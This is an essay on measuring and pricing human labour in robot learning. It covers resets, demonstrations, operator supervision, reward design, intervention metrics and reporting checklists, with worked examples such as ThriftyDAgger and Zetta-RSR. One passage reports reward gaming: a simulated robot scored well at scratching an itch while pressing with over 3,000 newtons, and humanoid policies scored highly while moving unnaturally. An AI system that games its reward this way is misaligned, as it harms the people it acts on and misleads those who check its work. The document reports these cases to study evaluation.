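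Large pretrained models still depend on frequent resets. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. These models turn images and written instructions into robot movements. With a reset before every task, both reached 65% success. With one reset every four tasks, OpenVLA reached 37% and SpatialVLA 25%. With one every 32 tasks, they reached 0% and 2%.

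Better-timed resets recovered much of the loss. Objects tended to scatter until the robot could no longer reach them, after which it learned nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore added a reset whenever an object fell off the table or went out of reach. This raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64% when scheduled resets came every 32 tasks and the arm already returned to its usual pose automatically between tasks. The rule also did best when every strategy was allowed 1,000 resets. However, it used object positions from the simulator, and on a physical robot a detector or a person would have to notice that an object had fallen or gone out of reach.

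### Six hours with 30 interruptions

FIND, a system for practice on a physical robot, avoids most resets by choosing tasks that suit the current scene. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, an AI model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The software then picks one, favouring those the robot has recently done badly.

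In a representative six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to restore the scene 30 times: 21 times because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, seven because objects were hard to separate, and two because an object was out of reach. Resetting after every attempt would have taken about 15 times as many interventions.

The robot needed help every 12 minutes on average, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Someone could do other work nearby but could not leave the robot to practise overnight. Other tasks may allow much longer runs. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work in which a robot hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets, using tasks that reset one another.

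Fang and colleagues report the number of recoveries but not how long they took. Telrandhe and Sharma timed the human work on their own robot, a low-cost arm that repeatedly put a cube in a tray and took it out again. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds, and one repair took 130 seconds. At those rates, FIND's 30 recoveries would have taken between 4 and 65 minutes. If someone had to stay with the robot throughout, the total would be six operator hours.

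A single accident can dominate a measurement of human time. Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules for when the robot should ask for help. With the first, it asked only when the cube was out of reach, and people spent 2.3 seconds per successful attempt. With the second, it also asked after two failures in a row, and they spent 10.4 seconds. But one 130-second repair accounts for about 60% of the human time under the second rule, so the difference is weaker evidence against that rule than it looks. The avoidable calls for help added only 0.8 seconds per success. The two rules together ran for just 51 minutes, too short to estimate how much human time rare accidents take.

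Extra practice for an autonomous baseline also takes human work because of the resets. An hour of 30-second attempts requires about 120 resets, or 18 minutes of work at 8.8 seconds each. In *CRONOS*, a model trained for 2.9 million steps with a reset every 80 steps needed about 36,000 resets, which would take a person 89 hours at that rate. A proposal to replace the operator with a longer autonomous run should include this time.

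### Judging success and setting up the task

AutoSERL, which replaces an operator's corrections with rules, needs only one demonstration per task. Liu and colleagues also had people mark success during training, and they replayed each demonstration on the robot to find two recovery points: a safe position to retreat to and a point of stable contact with the object.

They also set separate limits on the robot's movement for each task. On the insertion tasks, the gripper could move at most 3 cm sideways from its starting position and turn about half a degree. Limits like these can prevent accidents, but they also leave the learner much less to explore. By choosing them, an engineer gives the learner information about where the solution lies.

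An attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so someone had to watch and mark the success as it happened, though this is easier than steering a robot. Measured by the time a person had to be present, AutoSERL saved much less work than one might expect from its name, because its total training time on the six tasks was only 35% shorter than HIL-SERL's.

Software can also label attempts as successes or failures. The success classifier in the original HIL-SERL study required human work once per task instead of repeated marking. FIND needed no human success labels during training because a general-purpose AI model compared images from before and after each attempt. The model's labels matched human labels on all 100 test pairs, so its true accuracy is probably above 96%.

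Simpler detectors can also take a lot of work. Telrandhe and Sharma's detector only had to locate one cube, but they had to correct it three times. The camera angle made a cube in the tray appear to be outside it, a cube passing over the tray appeared to be inside it, and the arm blocked the view at the moment of release. Their log of human time during practice does not include this debugging.

### Demonstrations recorded before practice

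FIND's six hours of practice also came after people had recorded 400 demonstrations, 50 for each task. Assuming 15 seconds each, that would be 100 minutes of recorded movement, not counting resets or failed recordings. The robot had a 55% success rate from the demonstrations, and practice raised it to an average of 71.9% over five runs. Most of the final success rate was therefore achieved before autonomous learning began.

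Telrandhe and Sharma used 119 demonstrations for the policies in their main sessions, 43 for placing the cube and 76 for retrieving it. They had also recorded 51 demonstrations over a wider area for an earlier placing policy. That policy succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, while the one trained on 43 demonstrations in a smaller area succeeded in all 10 trials there. The earlier recordings are part of the human work of finding out what worked, just as failed training runs are part of a tuning budget.

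These numbers matter when the rival method starts with fewer demonstrations, because the terms "autonomous" and "human-guided" describe when people helped but not how much. An autonomous learner with 400 demonstrations and no corrections may have received more human input than a human-guided one with 20 demonstrations and an hour of supervision.

### Watching for danger

Someone may also have to watch the robot in case it damages itself or its surroundings. *UniIntervene++* automates part of the operator's job but keeps a human override available "as an external safety layer". Its intervention rate counts only the steps under human control, so the rate could be close to zero even if a person had to be present the whole time.

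The supervision a robot needs depends mainly on the equipment. Telrandhe and Sharma's small arm completed two cycles of placing and retrieving with nobody watching, but a heavier or faster robot could do more damage. An autonomous baseline needs at least as much protection as a human-guided learner on the same robot, since nobody steers it away from hazards as it explores. If a paper counts the time an operator spends watching the human-guided method, it should apply the same safety rule to the baseline.

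### How long does it take to design a reward?

The hours an engineer spends on a dense reward are also human work and should count toward the baseline's total. Researchers rarely record them. Knox and colleagues found that rewards for autonomous driving were usually designed by trial and error, but the engineers' hours can't be worked out from the number of trials.

The clearest figure is two hours, from a footnote in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers spent that long writing their own reward to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The reward worked, but they thought the backflip was much less elegant than the one they had already taught the robot using about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. Those choices took less than an hour.

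This comparison favours human feedback, but it covers only one task, and the team that timed it had an interest in the result. The hour also excludes the work of developing the preference-learning software. Even so, the comparison is more useful than one that counts the evaluator's hour but ignores the time spent writing the reward by hand.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) timed people designing rewards. Their main studies had 30 participants for a grid world and 60 for a robot arm. Participants adjusted sliders for the reward weights until a planned path matched the one on the screen. They sometimes looked for one reward that worked in every environment and sometimes designed a separate reward for each, which software then combined. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average and gave better results in new environments.

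In a follow-up with sets of three to nine environments, the saving was clear only with five. Design time rose with the number of environments, so the time needed to design a dense reward depends on how many environments it has to work in. These are relative times for online workers who already knew the correct path and could immediately see the effect of a change. An engineer who has to train a policy after each change may take far longer, though much of that time would be spent waiting.

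This effort can be large, as in the racing game Gran Turismo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares an automated method with GT Sophy, an AI driver that outraces top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined GT Sophy's reward over time, and a single full training run takes about ten days. Ma and colleagues write that their method can replace "countless hours" of expert design, but they don't estimate how many.

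Their method has a language model write the rewards and another AI model choose the best resulting driver. This reduced the amount of reward design people had to do, but a person still commented on the chosen driver before the next round, and the researchers had to name and annotate the game's data so that the language model could use it.

Checking is still necessary because a policy can score well and still behave badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, one simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated videos of simulated humanoids and found that all nine policies scoring above 75% on the benchmark's own reward moved unnaturally. People wrote that reward, so the problem is not limited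 to automated design.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment that would record human hours for reward design alongside a language model's usage. It predicts a tenfold reduction in design time. For now, there is no good general estimate of how much human work a dense reward takes.

### Should one-off work count?

One reasonable objection is that design work happens once, while an operator has to return for every new training run. If many tasks share the same reward code and equipment, counting all the design work toward the first task overstates how much human work the baseline uses. The strength of this objection depends on how many tasks actually share that work.

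If F is the one-off work in hours, v the additional work for each task and n the number of tasks, the average human work per task is

F/n + v.

Suppose engineers spend 20 hours building a reward template and a success detector for an autonomous learner, plus half an hour adapting them to each task. The human-guided method takes five hours to set up and two hours of an operator's time per task.

| Tasks | Autonomous, hours per task | Human-guided, hours per task |
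|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

For one task, the autonomous learner uses almost three times as much human work as the human-in-the-loop learner. At ten tasks they use the same amount, and at 100 the autonomous learner uses about a third as much. A paper that ignored the one-off work would report half an hour per task for the autonomous learner and two hours for the human-in-the-loop learner, whatever the number of tasks. That comparison is close to correct only at 100 tasks.

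Benchmark rewards are an extreme case of reuse. *RDA* (2026), which tests automated reward design, takes its dense baselines from the benchmarks' developers and describes them as "expert human engineering effort". The developers' hours are spread over every study that uses the benchmark, so each study's share is tiny. A company with a new product to assemble has no existing reward to reuse, so it should count all the hours it would need to write one.

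Much of the work that looks one-off must be repeated for each task. AutoSERL used the same four numerical settings on all six tasks, but every task needed its own demonstration, recovery points and movement limits. FIND needed another 50 demonstrations for each task. Only work that carries over unchanged belongs in F. The value of n should be the number of tasks a lab has completed or firmly plans, because dividing by enough hypothetical tasks would make any method's human work look small.

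Human guidance can be reused too. Ji and Chen trained new policies on the ratings that GUIDE's 50 trainers had already given, without asking for more. If a factory trains one policy with two hours of an operator's help and installs it on 100 identical robots, the operator has spent just over a minute per robot. A comparison that divides the engineer's hours by the number of uses but counts all the operator's hours against a single robot would be biased towards the autonomous learner.

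## How should human labour be measured and priced?

A lab choosing between an operator and a longer autonomous run has to express the costs of both in the same unit. Papers measure human work in at least five ways, and the choice of measure can change which method looks cheaper.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries or interventions | Each question or takeover | How long each one lasts |
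| Intervention rate | Share of steps under human control | Watching, resets, pauses |
| Recorded demonstration time | Length of the saved recordings | Preparation, resets, failed attempts, breaks |
| Operator hours | All the time a person must be present | How tiring the work is |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding people found the work | How long it took |

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used the intervention rate to measure how much work their system, Sirius, saved. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it is about to fail, and the robot retrains on the results. The rate fell from round to round but, as with UniIntervene++, it left out the time spent watching. Liu and colleagues call this measure of workload "simplistic".

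The share of steps that a human controls can fall while the human work rises. In one experiment, each round lasted until the number of human-controlled steps reached a third of the number of steps in the original demonstrations. If those steps make up 30% of the first round and 10% of the last, the last round is three times as long, and someone has to watch all of it.

An operator can spend far longer watching the robot than steering it. When the operator of the rebuilt HIL-SERL joined late, they worked 3.1 hours but controlled the robot for only about 20 minutes of that time.

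### One experiment, three rankings

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules for when a person should take over from a robot. Under HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to take over. Under ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when a situation is unlike those in its human data, or when it estimates that it will probably fail. With each method, a simulated arm learned to thread a ring over a peg, starting from the same 30 demonstrations and training for another 10,000 steps.

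| | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 124 | 84 |
| Steps under human control | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Steps a person had to watch or control | 10,000 | 4,153 |
| Success alone after training | 57% | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger needed a third fewer interventions, but they lasted much longer, so the person was in control for 2.4 times as many steps. If time spent watching also counts, ThriftyDAgger needed less than half as much of the person's attention.

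Hoque and colleagues combine the number and length of interventions in one formula for the burden on the person:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of interventions, I is their average length in steps, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, also in steps. For this experiment, the burden is 124L + 1,705 with HG-DAgger and 84L + 4,153 with ThriftyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if L is more than about 61 steps.

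However, the formula also omits the time a supervisor spends watching. If we count the 8,295 steps that the HG-DAgger supervisor had to watch, ThriftyDAgger requires less human labour even if switching takes no time.

### Ten people and three robots

The same researchers then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, using each of four methods in random order. With three of the methods, the robots asked for help, and people played a card-matching game between requests. SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger uses the same test but keeps the person in control for longer to reduce the number of switches. With the fourth method, HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots throughout and could not play.

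| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Other seconds in the session | 260 | 165 | 194 | 260 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |

People supplied 19% of the robots' actions with HG-DAgger and 18% with ThriftyDAgger, so the two methods have almost the same intervention rate. People also spent the same amount of time not steering, 260 seconds, but with HG-DAgger they spent it watching the robots, while with ThriftyDAgger they could play a game. HG-DAgger therefore took 793 seconds of a person's attention and ThriftyDAgger took 365. Part of that gap comes from the software rather than the methods, because showing all three robots at once slowed the HG-DAgger sessions.

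The card game measures the value of the time that a method leaves free. People found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, mostly because they had more free time. They also found slightly more pairs per free minute (7.6 against 6.5), perhaps because the robots interrupted them less often.

After using four methods, ten people rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 to 5 on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger scored worse than the other two. SafeDAgger took less steering time than HG-DAgger, but it interrupted people 22 times in about ten minutes, often in situations that seemed nearly identical to them. Measuring only hours would leave out the burden of these interruptions. But nobody can convert a frustration score of 4 into money, and ratings made from memory by so few people give only a rough ranking.

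### When most of the work is watching

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how much human labour it takes to supervise a learner that must never make certain mistakes. A person watched every frame of an Atari game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", until a program had learned to do the blocking. In Pong, a catastrophe meant the paddle getting too close to the bottom of the screen.

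The person's time is the number of frames they judge multiplied by t, the seconds each judgement takes. The program needs a certain number of labelled catastrophes, N_cat, before it can take over. If there is only one catastrophe in every ρ frames, the person has to judge ρ × N_cat frames to find that many. The total time is therefore

C = t × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame. The program needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and only one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, so the person had to judge about 19,920 frames. That takes 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Counting only the time spent judging the 120 catastrophes would give 96 seconds.

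The learner soon stopped trying to enter the forbidden zone, and catastrophes fell to about one frame in 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 333 eight-hour shifts. So a better learner can take far more human time to supervise, and the labour measured early in training may be a poor guide to the labour needed later.

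Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the same formula and made catastrophes more frequent by sometimes starting the learner next to an obstacle and by withholding the penalty for hitting it, so that the learner would keep making the mistake. Supervision took three to five hours per task, at an estimated 0.1 seconds per judgement, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed. At the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong, the same judgements would have taken 24 to 40 hours.

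The formula leaves out work people do after they finish watching. In another game, Road Runner, the first blocking program failed, and Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in its 20,000 training labels. The retrained program let through a twentieth as many deaths per frame. C doesn't include those 20 minutes, which were probably the most productive in the whole experiment.

### Return on human effort

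Some researchers divide performance by human time to get a single score. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, define the return on human effort for a fleet of N robots and M people as the expected value of

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

Human time here means time spent steering or resetting robots. The 1 prevents a division by zero when nobody helps.

This measure can also give a higher score to a fleet that does much less work. With 100 robots, ten people and a reward of 1 for each completed task, a fleet that completes 5,000 tasks using 1,000 units of human time scores 0.5. A fleet that completes only 20 tasks, or 0.4% as many, with no human help scores 2.0, which is four times as high.

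Hoque and colleagues saw something similar in their own tests, in which a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube. One rule sent help only to the robots that were least certain what to do. Early on, it had the highest return on human effort but very few successes. Hoque and colleagues infer that the rule was sending almost no help, "resulting in erratic ratio calculations".

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque et al., 2023) reports a return of 1.66 for a method that never stacked a cube in a cube-stacking experiment. The return was positive because its numerator, the reward, gave partial credit. In the block-pushing experiment, a method trained only on demonstrations completed 20 tasks on average, and a method with human corrections completed seven. *IIFL* reports a return of 0.13 for the second method but doesn't report one for the first, because it calculates returns only for methods with corrections.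 Used this way, the return can't show whether the corrections were worth having.

Because of the factor M/N, doubling the number of people on call doubles the score if they give the same total help, even though the wage bill also doubles. The score also counts tasks completed during training, including those completed with a person's help, but not what the robots can do afterwards. On the cube-turning task, Hoque and colleagues' own method had the best return, but robots trained with it later completed 6,033 tasks without anyone steering them, compared with 7,360 for robots trained by helping randomly chosen members of the fleet.

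The ten "humans" in the simulated experiments were copies of a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which never tired and could switch between robots instantly. The method's main reported advantage, a return up to 8.8 times that of other methods, is therefore a saving in simulated labour. In a physical test with four robot arms, the researchers did the steering and resetting themselves, and the advantage was small.

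### Zetta-RSR: is the saving 41% or 95%?

*Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports unusually detailed labour figures. The system starts with a vision-language-action model trained on human demonstrations. An AI agent then monitors the robot and takes over when the model performs poorly, and the successful attempts become new training data. One operator supervises four robots at a time.

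Two operators spent 64 person-hours (four eight-hour days each) recording 600 demonstrations of five household tasks. The recordings total 24 hours, less than 40% of that labour. The rest went on preparation, resets and breaks. The human-only condition used all 600 demonstrations. Zetta-RSR used 300, counted as 32 person-hours, plus about six hours of supervision. With the model π0.5, Zetta-RSR reached 82.8% success and the human-only condition reached 68.4%.

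The abstract describes the result differently, as six hours of extra human effort for data equivalent to 48 hours of human collection. The 48 hours come from multiplying 1,200 new trajectories (recorded attempts) by 2.4 minutes, the average length of a demonstration. This figure covers only recorded motion and, according to the appendix, does not measure labour saved. Each demonstration took 6.4 minutes of labour, so 1,200 of them would take 128 person-hours.

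| What is compared | Human collection | Zetta-RSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion in 1,200 trajectories, against supervision | 48 hours | 6 hours | 8 |
| Labour to demonstrate 1,200 trajectories, against supervision | 128 hours | 6 hours | 21 |
| The same, for the 600 trajectories from real robots | 64 hours | 6 hours | 11 |
| All logged labour in the two arms | 64 hours | 38 hours | 1.7 |

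The saving in labour ranges from 41% to 95% across the rows. Only the last row compares work that people actually did in both arms. The others assume that a trajectory from the agent is worth as much as a human demonstration, which is doubtful for the half that came from simulation. Adding 900 simulated trajectories to the first 300 demonstrations raised success from 32.8% to 45.2%. Adding 300 more human demonstrations raised it to 68.4%.

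The figures are also inconsistent. An appendix breakdown links the 82.8% to 900 simulated and 900 real trajectories, and gives 75.2% for 600 of each. If the breakdown is right, 38 person-hours produced a 75.2% success rate, and reaching 82.8% took about 41 person-hours. Some of Zetta-RSR's lead over the human-only arm may also come from the agent's help during the tests, although a version tested without its recovery system still reached 79.2%. Zetta-RSR beats the human-only arm on any of these figures.

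Unlogged labour is the bigger uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues exclude the work of preparing and debugging the simulation, and their totals don't cover the time they spent reviewing and cleaning the data. The logged saving is 26 person-hours, so if the unlogged work took one engineer more than about three days, Zetta-RSR used more labour than the human-only arm. Simulating five tasks could well take that much work, though a lab could reuse some of it for later tasks.

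### From hours to money

Labour is only part of the bill, because robots and computers cost money too. If a method uses H person-hours, R robot-hours and G hours of GPU time, its total cost is

wH + rR + gG,

where w, r and g are the prices per hour. When the people involved earn different wages, wH becomes a sum with one term for each.

Take an invented example in which both methods end up with 90% success. The human-guided learner trains for three hours with an operator present throughout. The autonomous learner needs one hour of a person's time for preparation and then trains for 13 hours. Each uses one robot and one GPU while it trains. Their costs are equal when

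3w + 3r + 3g = w + 13r + 13g,

which gives w = 5(r + g). If a robot-hour costs $8 and a GPU-hour $2, the break-even wage is $50. Below that, the human-guided learner is cheaper, and above it, the autonomous one is. In general, the break-even wage is the extra cost of machine time divided by the person-hours saved.

That wage depends heavily on the cost of robot time. It falls to $25 at $3 per robot-hour and rises to $100 at $18. Two labs that both pay their operators $40 an hour could therefore get identical results from the same experiment and correctly choose different methods, because their robot time costs different amounts.

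It also depends on how good the policy has to be. Suppose the two learners in the example reach three levels of success after these training times, and machine time costs $10 an hour in total.

| Success rate | Human-guided | Autonomous | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 9 hours | None, human-guided always cheaper |
| 90% | 3 hours | 13 hours | $50 |
| 97% | 6 hours | 15 hours | $18 |

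At a wage of $30, the human-guided learner is cheaper to train to 90%, but the autonomous learner is cheaper to train to 97%. A single cost figure for each method would not show this difference. A plot of performance against total cost shows where the two curves cross, and redrawing it at a few different prices shows how far the crossing moves.

Zheng and colleagues' results allow a rough version of such a plot, counting only person-hours. If supervision time was proportional to the number of real trajectories, Zetta-RSR reached 56.0% success after 35 person-hours, 75.2% after 38 and 82.8% after 41, while the human-only arm reached 68.4% after 64. If Zetta-RSR also took 26 hours of unlogged preparation, it would have reached 75.2% after 64 hours, still nearly seven points above the human-only arm. The preparation could therefore take somewhat longer than 26 hours before Zetta-RSR lost its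 advantage.

Machine time for collecting the data has little effect on the comparison. The simulation used 40 GPU-hours, which at an assumed $2 per hour comes to $80, or about $3 for every person-hour saved. Supervised collection took 24 robot-hours, probably no more than recording another 300 demonstrations would have taken. Training and the AI agent's own computing would add to the cost. The wage of whoever prepared the simulation probably matters more. If an engineer costs twice as much per hour as an operator, 13 hours of preparation by an engineer would cancel the logged saving.

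Sharing one person among several robots can also leave robots idle. In the ten-person study of ThriftyDAgger, the robots were idle for an average of 26 to 38 of the 350 steps, depending on the method. This hardly matters if the robots are cheap, but if they are expensive, the idle time could cost more than the labour that sharing saves.

### What if no single price is right?

One objection is that human time has no fixed price. If only one person in a lab can do the task well, the lab can't buy more of that person's time at their hourly wage. It gives up the other work they would have done, and beyond a certain point they have no more hours to give.

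A limit on hours describes this situation better than a price. Hoque and colleagues set up ThriftyDAgger to match the person's behaviour as closely as possible while keeping the burden below a fixed level. They suggest the limit could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. In the invented example, a lab with only two hours of an expert's time can't get the human-guided learner to 90% at any wage. The autonomous learner needs one hour, so it is the only option.

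Safety rules can make the autonomous learner more expensive than the human-guided one. If someone has to be present whenever a robot moves, the autonomous learner needs 13 hours of supervision and one hour of preparation, while the human-guided learner needs three hours in total, so the autonomous learner is more expensive at any wage. This is still true if one person can watch four robots, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which reduces supervision to 3.25 hours per robot. With ten robots per person, the autonomous learner needs 2.3 person-hours in total and becomes cheaper once the wage passes about $143 an hour.

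Required supervision can also make human guidance almost free. Sirius learns while the robot is doing useful work, and its operator has to be there anyway to make sure the work gets done. If the lab would pay for that supervision with or without learning, the guidance adds only the work of recording the corrections and training on them. An hour of watching may therefore cost nothing extra in a factory that already employs a supervisor, but cost a full hour's wage in a lab that hires one for the experiment.

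These objections rule out a universal exchange rate between people and machines, but some comparisons don't need prices. A method that reaches the same performance with fewer person-hours, robot-hours and GPU-hours is cheaper whatever those hours cost, as long as they are the same kind of hours. An hour of an engineer's time can't simply replace an hour of an operator's, so Zetta-RSR's unlogged simulation work would need to be recorded separately.

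## What should a paper report?

Readers can separate an engineer's hours from an operator's only if researchers report both. In an appendix to *Mulligan*, Ankile and colleagues compiled what has been reported about human input and robot time for five robot-learning systems, including their own. The table shows one task for each system. ConRFT fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with human corrections, while RL-100 practises by itself after learning from demonstrations.

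| System and task | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Autonomous experience | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit-board insertion | 20 | none used | not stated | 20 minutes |
| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | 20 | curve of the intervention rate | 28,000 steps, including human ones | 1.25 hours |
| ConRFT, inserting a wheel | 30 | curve of the intervention rate | 80–120 attempts, one range for all tasks | 1 hour |
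| RL-100, folding a box | 200 | none used | 794 attempts | 15.3 hours |
| *Mulligan*, inserting a marker | 100 | 38,017 human steps, including demonstrations | 43,509 steps | 91 minutes recorded, plus 367 minutes of tests |

HIL-SERL and ConRFT plot the intervention rate but don't report the number of interventions or the total time under human control. Readers can estimate the total time from the plot. For example, if the rate fell steadily from 50% to zero over 28,000 steps, the person controlled about 7,000 of them. But readers can't tell from the plot whether those steps came from 70 interventions of 100 steps each or 700 interventions of ten.

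Ankile and colleagues give exact step counts because their software recorded who was in control at each step. However, their count of human steps includes the 100 initial demonstrations, which probably make up about half of the count (at a median of 12.7 seconds each and 15 steps per second).

They also did not log how long their sessions lasted. The 91 minutes cover only recorded motion, while SERL's 20 minutes include resets and computing. They could time one session from when its files were saved. That session took about 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recordings. At that ratio, recording the 91 minutes would have taken about four and a half hours.

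Starting positions are just as hard to compare. In SERL's cable task, the arm's starting position varies within 20 by 20 cm while the object stays fixed, and the robot measures its position relative to where it started. RL-100's box can start anywhere within 75 by 55 cm, but in most demonstrations it was turned by less than 30 degrees. A paper therefore needs to report what moves, how far, and how the researchers chose the positions for training and tests.

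### Do checklists change practice?

Journals and conferences have tried to prevent omissions with checklists, with mixed results. In May 2013, the *Nature* journals began requiring authors to complete one when revising life-science papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compared how papers from before and after the change reported randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions. A paper met the randomisation criterion if it stated whether the study was randomised, even if the answer was no.

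Among animal studies, the number that covered all the relevant items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, so most still omitted at least one. In similar papers from other journals, the number was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. This comparison makes a general trend an unlikely explanation for the rise, though something else may have changed at the *Nature* journals at the same time.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result. The journal *PLOS ONE* requested a checklist for about half of 1,689 animal-research manuscripts. No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. The only requirement that improved was describing how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1% of papers. Manuscripts could proceed without the checklist after a second request, and nobody compared the answers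 with the text. Hair and colleagues suggest stricter policies or a focus on a few key items, which is consistent with the better result at *Nature*.

Machine learning has no such trial. NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, introduced a checklist in 2019, and conferences on language processing followed. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four of those conferences. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than a manual check had found in 50 earlier papers, with little further change over the following year.

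Authors' answers about their own papers probably overstate the improvement. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors at NeurIPS 2019 said they had supplied code with their submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions.

Some authors also put little effort into their answers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied the published checklists from a 2025 conference. About 45% of the "no" answers that needed a justification had either none or one of at most ten words. In the main track, 15.5% of checklists contained contradictions, such as a "no" to using any data or software followed by a description of its documentation. The study also found few "yes" answers to questions about human annotators, but this is weaker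 evidence because a paper without annotators has nothing to report.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that such checklists verify "intention, not execution", because someone who made up their results could still complete one. But many faults in human-guided comparisons are omissions, and a reviewer can spot an omission if the list is short and each answer refers to a specific place in the paper.

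The current NeurIPS instructions, reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), are a reasonable model for enforcement. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. Authors justify each answer in a sentence or two. Allowing a justified "no" suits robotics, where some labs can't run every control.

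### A short standard

Existing checklists cover part of what a human-guided comparison should report. Eimer and colleagues offer a 17-item checklist for tuning, which includes the search space, the budget, the reason for any difference in budget between methods, the seeds for tuning and testing, and the final settings. They also want authors who borrow settings from earlier work to report how those settings were obtained, and prefer a new search if this is unknown.

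The checklist that Jinnath and Zhao studied covers how researchers recruited, paid and instructed their annotators, but not the annotators' hours or expertise. A standard for human-guided learning also has to cover hours, expertise, the reward and the controls.

The requirements should depend on the claim. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations of an engineered system from scientific studies of how algorithms behave. A team that only wants to show that its robot can insert a plug needs no autonomous baseline, as long as it doesn't credit the result to the human's help. If it does credit the human's help, the second column of the table applies. The last column applies to stronger claims, such as that human guidance beats autonomous learning in general or is worth the effort.

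| Item | Every comparison reports | Error this prevents | A strong claim also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | All terms and weights, discount factor, time step, rules for ending an attempt | Misreading a score or rebuilding the wrong baseline | Separate results for each outcome that matters |
| Same learner without the human | Its results, with nothing else changed | Crediting the person with the effect of the algorithm or the demonstrations | The strongest known autonomous method |
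| Dense reward | Results with one, or the reason there are none | Mistaking a fix for a sparse reward for a unique human contribution | A serious attempt at a dense reward |
| Tuning | Settings, runs and pilot sessions spent on each arm | Mistaking better tuning for a better method | Equal budgets, or a larger one for the baseline |
| Trainers | Number, expertise, role in the project, exclusions, restarts | Generalising from one skilled or hand-picked person | Several trainers from outside the team |
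| Seeds | Seeds for tuning and testing, and the result of every run | Mistaking luck for an effect | Enough runs to rule out a zero difference |
| Person-hours | Hours by activity for each arm, including watching | Treating human work as free | A baseline with the same total cost |
| Starting states | What varies, how far, and how it was sampled | Applying a result to a wider task | Tests across the whole range in the claim |

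Most items in the second column only require researchers to write down what they already have. Reward weights, for example, are already in the code, yet only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely had described its learning problem thoroughly. Running the same learner without the human is the only item that always takes extra robot time, and a more detailed description can't replace that run.

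### The standard filled in for one study

Suppose a lab trains a robot arm to insert a plug. The same learner trains for 60 minutes under each of three conditions: sparse reward with human corrections, sparse reward alone, and dense reward alone. The robot resets itself inside a fenced cell, so nobody has to attend the runs without corrections. All the numbers are invented, and the hours exclude work shared by all three conditions, such as building the success detector.

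| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for full insertion, otherwise 0; discount factor 0.97; ten steps per second; attempts end at insertion or after 300 steps |
| Same learner without the human | Same 20 demonstrations; 60% success, against 90% with corrections |
| Dense reward | Potential-based shaping with Φ = −0.02 × distance to the socket in cm, and zero when an attempt ends; 84% success |
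| Tuning | 12 settings with three seeds each for both unguided arms, in an existing simulator; the guided arm reused the sparse arm's settings and had two one-hour pilot sessions |
| Trainers | Six technicians from outside the team, each with 30 minutes of practice; a seventh withdrew before training; no restarts |
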